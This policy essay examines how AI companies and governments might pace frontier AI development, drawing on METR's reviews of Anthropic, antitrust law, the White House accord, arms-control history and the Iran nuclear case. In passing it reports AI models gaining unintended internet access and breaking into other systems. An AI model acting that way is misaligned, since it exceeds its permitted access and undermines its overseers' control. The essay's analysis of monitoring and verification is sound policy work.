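Some companies have written this worry into their safety policies. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever anyone else did.

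Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic argued in June against slowing alone. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Anthropic Calls For Slowdown In Global AI Development* quotes its warning that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

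Companies may reasonably worry about slowing down while their competitors don't, but a promise to slow down only if the others do is hard to break. If five companies each promise to slow down once the other four have, all five can keep their word while continuing at full speed.

### What companies held back anyway

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the details of its pause, and Reuters reported a shelved release in September.

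| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests |
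| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | To improve security and alignment |

Altman told reporters in July that OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. So companies do sometimes pause training without waiting for their competitors to do the same.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. A company might do either because its product was faulty, without having any view on how fast AI should improve. During the 11-day pause in September, OpenAI launched a range of new products at its developer conference.

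Anthropic's delay is closer to real pacing, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped. At that rate, the company would need roughly 150 such delays to gain the extra year Amodei wants.

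The forecast leaves out whatever Anthropic's staff achieve during those six weeks, which could be worth more than the 2 to 3 days. It is still a good argument for a shared limit, because if every leading company waited six weeks at the same time, none could use the delay to catch up, and the danger would probably recede by much more.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies are unlikely to trust each other's promises to wait unless somebody checks. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting some, and they had started work by late November. Their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished products.

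The bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model can read a bank's internal records and question its staff. The closest thing to a test of the AI version so far is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which differed from bank supervision in several ways:

| | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's consent |
| Who pays | The regulator, partly from fees on banks | METR, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models |
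| Who can end it | The regulator | Anthropic, since no law requires it to continue |
| What outsiders learn | Very little | METR's main conclusions, without the details Anthropic redacts |
| Power to order changes | Yes | None |

METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That removes an obvious conflict of interest. However, an evaluator that depends on a company for access still has a reason to soften its criticism, because a company that dislikes the findings may refuse access next time.

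The work was also small. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people working for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. Lorica adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR had even less information when it assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

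Competing companies can accept the same outside assessor, at least for a month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in letting METR assess the risk from AI agents they use internally.

The banking model may itself be weakening. In March, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported risk managers' warnings that the United States was replacing bank supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence.

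### What METR found at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise it. Two more reviews, in October and November, covered the August edition.

The October review dealt with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods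 would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagreed about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that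 the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and she read the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

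Nobody can measure this speed-up precisely enough to settle a dispute over whether it has reached a factor of two. METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and it fell to 1.4 when the comparison included other developers' models. A company could honestly claim to be on either side of the threshold. Anthropic also writes the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated it since the previous report. If several companies shared a limit like this, someone outside them would have to set the method of measurement and decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

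METR's reviews are still the best evidence that outside access is worth having. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the private report was less reassuring than the public one. But Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish its criticism, so the reviews can't show how evaluators would fare at a company with something to hide.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

When competing firms agree to slow down together, they also agree to delay a better product. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually rule against deals between competitors to limit output, even if their purpose was good.

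Safety is a poor defence for competitors accused of illegally agreeing to limit competition. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the society could not justify its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Agreeing to slow a technology can also break the law. In 1969 the US government sued the country's carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

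On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers will have to show an agreement existed, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. If the subscribers win, they can recover three times their losses.

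A pause that a company makes on its own is therefore fairly safe. A public offer to slow down if competitors do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that merely invited rivals to collude. This is a problem because rivals who distrust each other would normally start to cooperate by making conditional offers. The July letter was legally safer, because American courts give companies wide protection when they lobby the government together.

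Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can usually share test methods or warn each other about an attack without a waiver, but may need one to decide jointly how fast to train models. Amodei calls some of the most useful coordination "legally challenging" and thinks it will require government support.

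In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because an exemption could let the biggest companies keep out newcomers or delay improvements that customers want. But guidance only tells companies what regulators intend to do, so it would not stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September.

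A legal limit would avoid most of this trouble, because each company would obey the government without needing to agree on anything with its competitors. In November Amodei proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers would then have to solve the problem instead of the companies, and so far they have passed no such law.

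### The White House accord

The companies have a set of promises instead of a law. On September 29, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else.

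Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It originally had no dates either, but the companies have since agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
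| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

These steps could catch a careless company. For example, the accord's controls should stop models from breaking into other systems, as several of the signatories' models have done. But an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as intended may find little to criticize if the company designed weak controls. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

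The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese company. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, but they would be unwise to discuss pace at those meetings, because the US Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from government officials does not protect competitors who make an illegal agreement.

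### What to look for by mid-2027

Hiring an auditor on time will prove very little, because it costs these companies almost nothing. By mid-2027 the auditors will have had about six months, which is long enough to find something a company doesn't want to hear.

It would be a good sign if an auditor published a serious criticism and kept the job, and a better one if a company postponed a profitable release or a large training run because of an auditor's findings while a competitor went ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have already held work back on their own judgement, but a delay like this would be new evidence that an outsider's judgement could make them do it.

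Anthropic's delay offers an earlier check. The company's evaluators could confirm from internal records that pretraining did not begin before January and that the chips were not moved to equivalent work. If another leading company then accepted a delay of similar length and let the same evaluators confirm it, that would be the first real evidence of reciprocity. The two companies would have to decide separately, because a joint decision would give the subscribers' lawyers more evidence.

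If a company replaced its auditor after a bad report, or raised a threshold just before reaching it, that would show that the promises hold only while they are convenient. Six clean audits that nobody outside the companies can see would be harder to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had been careful or the auditors had been timid.

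## What happens when a violation is found

An auditor's or inspector's report of a violation changes little unless somebody acts on it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from the violation. He returned to the subject in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

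*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's answers. World opinion would be a weak penalty because people forget quickly. Sanctions would be hard to keep up because the injured country would have other interests to protect. The injured country could restore the pre-treaty military balance, but a cheat who expected nothing worse would think "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country would have to be ready to go further, which would mean paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race.

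Two countries might agree to stop training larger AI models, and one might then train in secret for six months. If the other resumed training at the same speed after finding out, the violator would stay six months ahead.

The condition for deterrence by sabotage also applies to other penalties. If a party gains *G* by cheating unpunished and loses *P* if punished, the chance of punishment has to be above *G*/(*G* + *P*) to deter it. That chance is *d* × *r*, where *d* is the chance that monitors catch the cheat and *r* is the chance that the other parties then punish it.

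If monitors catch 90% of cheats and punishment always follows, a penalty just over one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the other parties punish only half of the cheats they catch, the penalty has to be about 1.2 times the gain. Even perfect monitoring would barely help in that case, because the penalty would still have to match the gain. Reliable punishment may therefore do more to deter cheating than better sensors.

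### Help or punishment

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. More often the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the staff or money to do what it promised, or the changes take longer than expected. They therefore prefer clarifying the rule and helping the government comply to imposing sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

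One example from Chayes and Chayes is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which banned tests of space-based missile defences. In the 1980s a special legal unit in the US Defense Department reviewed each proposed test and approved equipment that it judged too weak to count as a banned component. But the unit's rules were secret, and outsiders couldn't always see what made the equipment too weak. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI developer could likewise believe that a training run was legal for reasons only its own engineers could check.

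States can also use ambiguity to test what others will tolerate. The same treaty required countries to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km inside its border, with no reaction from the United States, and then built one about 700 km inside, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Chayes and Chayes consider this the one clear violation among the many that the United States alleged, and report speculation that American silence had encouraged it.

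Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that easy treaties distort the compliance record, just as a school orchestra can rehearse less and still avoid mistakes by playing simpler music. The further a treaty takes governments from what they would have done anyway, the more tempted they are to cheat.

To deter cheating, a punishment has to make the cheat lose at least as much as it gained, whether or not that seems fair. In one example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. If they agree to cut it by 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating.

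Downs and colleagues also cite the naval limits that the great powers agreed to in Washington in the 1920s. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%, which neither confusion nor poverty explains very well. American officials knew about or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. If an understaffed regulator reports an AI accident late, it probably needs help. A ceiling on training is a much deeper commitment, because a company or government could gain a great deal by exceeding it. That makes the case for punishment stronger. But negotiators would first have to settle questions such as whether later reinforcement learning counts as part of the same training run. Otherwise they could end up punishing people who had read the rule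 differently.

### Iran from the 2015 agreement to late 2026

Exiles exposed Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the IAEA then found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and eventually negotiations followed.

In the July 2015 agreement, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep at most 300 kg of it, and remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. With these limits, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily and monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. If Iran refused them access to a suspect site, the dispute could last no longer than 24 days. In return, other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

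The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. His administration argued that Iran had given too little and that the inspections were too weak. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

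Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants, so other governments knew its uranium stockpile was growing. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

On June 12, 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Israel had been preparing for months, so the vote probably did little to cause the attack.

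In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In August Britain, France and Germany used the "snapback" clause, which restored the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help bring the sanctions back but could not stop them. They returned in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran abandoned an arrangement it had reached with the agency that month to resume inspections.

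The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. According to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that IAEA inspectors would supervise the dilution and that the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. A week later, IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

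Inspections did not go ahead at the bombed sites. At a Security Council meeting in October, after the Board had sent the case there, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential.

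*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. They are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but had not been able to verify Iran's stockpile for about 17 months.

### Whether inspection or politics failed

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage supports an international AI inspectorate but warns that facts alone don't settle a crisis. He writes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and yet "bombs are still falling". He thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 nuclear agreement had survived.

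Inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal before the United States left it, and later measured Iran's growing stockpile of enriched uranium fairly precisely. Governments had years of warning but couldn't agree on what to do.

Inspection had its own failures, though. Inspectors found the traces at undeclared sites years after the work there had ended. Iran told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan only in June 2025. They were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, and they still don't know exactly where it is. They also couldn't tell whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Brundage says the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. He calls this the "last mile" problem. An AI inspector might count every chip in a data centre but miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature.

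The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but the agency lost track of the uranium Iran already had. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as saying that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. He is partly right, since inspectors were working in the enrichment plants until the bombing. But Iran is now keeping them out, and Western governments cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains. An attack on a data centre could similarly destroy the chips but leave a copy of the model somewhere that inspectors can't find.

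A threat of punishment is persuasive only if a country can avoid the punishment by complying. Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for about three years, but still lost much of the sanctions relief it had been promised when the United States withdrew in 2018. China would have reason to wonder whether the next American president would honour an AI agreement.

### Penalties for an AI violation

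| Penalty | Who could impose it | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The inspectorate, a government or a whistleblower | Hours | The accused can deny it and wait |
| Loss of votes, shared research or other benefits | The treaty's council | Days, if members agree | Means little to a country with strong AI of its own |
| Loss of chips and cloud services | Supplier countries and companies | Hours for rented computing, months or years for chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
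| Trade restrictions | Any group of governments | Weeks or months | Expensive against a large economy |
| Blacklisting | An association of governments or regulators | Months | Powerful members can resist |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | Any other party | At once, or after a notice period | Ends the restraint on everyone |
| Sabotage or force | A few states | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Could start a war |

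None of these penalties has to go through the Security Council, where a veto would block sanctions that bind every country, a binding order to admit inspectors, and UN authorisation to use force. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on proposals for settling it peacefully, but not on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each veto such measures against themselves, and Russia, Britain and France could do so to protect themselves or an ally.

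Losing access to chips would hurt most countries badly. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3 times a year, a country whose stock stopped growing would fall to about 55% of its former share after six months and 30% after a year. But it could still finish a training run on the chips it had. The penalty also depends on the violator. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less to take away, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. If an American company broke the rules with its government's support, Taiwan could stop making the company's chips, but is unlikely to do that to the country it relies on for defence.

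The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how trade restrictions can lead countries to join a treaty. Members had to stop buying those chemicals from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined in 1992 partly to avoid such restrictions. Downs and colleagues call the original protocol shallow because companies were already making most of the cuts. That is a fair objection to the 1987 text, but later amendments required members to phase out the main chemicals.

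The protocol also combined pressure with help. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the following year's deadline. Other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. An AI treaty could offer similar help to a government that wanted to comply but had no working regulator. Export restrictions would be harder to copy, since people can download open-weight models without going through customs.

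Blacklisting doesn't need a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, reviews countries' laws and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious gaps. It puts the worst, including Iran and North Korea, on a separate blacklist. Banks treat business with listed countries as risky. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

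The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Pakistan changed many of its financial laws and left the grey list after four years. A similar list for AI could name governments that don't supervise their developers, and chip sellers and cloud companies would be wary of them. But the Task Force decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't add Russia to the blacklist, although Ukraine wanted it to. The United States and China are both members and can block action against themselves, so a similar body for AI would probably be most useful against smaller countries.

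### How long a response takes

| Finding or complaint | Penalty | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Exiles expose Iran's enrichment work, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years and 4 months |
| The IAEA reports North Korea to the Security Council, 1993 | First UN sanctions, 2006 | 13 years |
| The United States accuses Russia of testing a banned missile, 2014 | American withdrawal from the treaty, 2019 | 5 years |
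| Investigators blame Syria for chemical attacks, 2020 | Suspension of its voting rights, 2021 | 1 year |
| Three European governments trigger snapback, August 2025 | UN sanctions on Iran return, September 2025 | 30 days |

The dates don't include threats that worked sooner. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought sanctions had helped persuade North Korea to accept a deal in the 1990s. Distance and politics also slowed governments' responses. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's.

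Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months. On the earlier assumptions, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so even snapback would take effect a day after the run finished. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than 2,000 in the time it took to impose the first UN sanctions on Iran. If they improve threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of more than 100.

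A late penalty can still be useful, because even after training, a model needs chips to serve customers or do research. But the quickest responses in the Iranian case were a bombing campaign that Israel had prepared in advance and a sanctions clause that diplomats had written ten years earlier.

### Automatic penalties and false alarms

Trade law offers another way round a veto. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects, including the winner. Downs and colleagues credit this change with making deeper trade agreements possible. Since 2019, however, the organisation's appeals court has had too few judges to hear cases because the United States blocks appointments. A country that loses can now stall the ruling by appealing it.

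Automatic penalties still need somebody to carry them out, as Russia and China showed by ignoring snapback. They also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating in a given year. Its monitors would raise an alarm 90% of the time if it were cheating and 10% of the time if it were not. Then only about 32% of alarms would be real, and an automatic heavy penalty would usually hit an innocent country. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also found a violation, the chance that the country was cheating would rise to about 81%.

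An AI agreement could therefore make the first response automatic but easy to reverse. After an alarm, the developer would save its work and pause the run while inspectors investigated. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to rent, pausing 100,000 chips costs roughly $5 million a day, which the other parties could refund if the alarm was false. Stopping chip deliveries or withdrawing from the treaty would require the second finding. Refusing to pause would count against the developer, though inspectors would have to allow for runs that could not stop safely, such as those controlling a hospital's systems.

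Someone would have to order the pause. The host government could act quickly, as Washington did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it might not if the run were its own. A remote switch would avoid that problem but bring back the danger of concentrated power. Rivals might also raise false alarms to slow each other down. One safeguard would be to require any country that demanded a pause to stop a similar-sized run of its own until the inspectors had finished.
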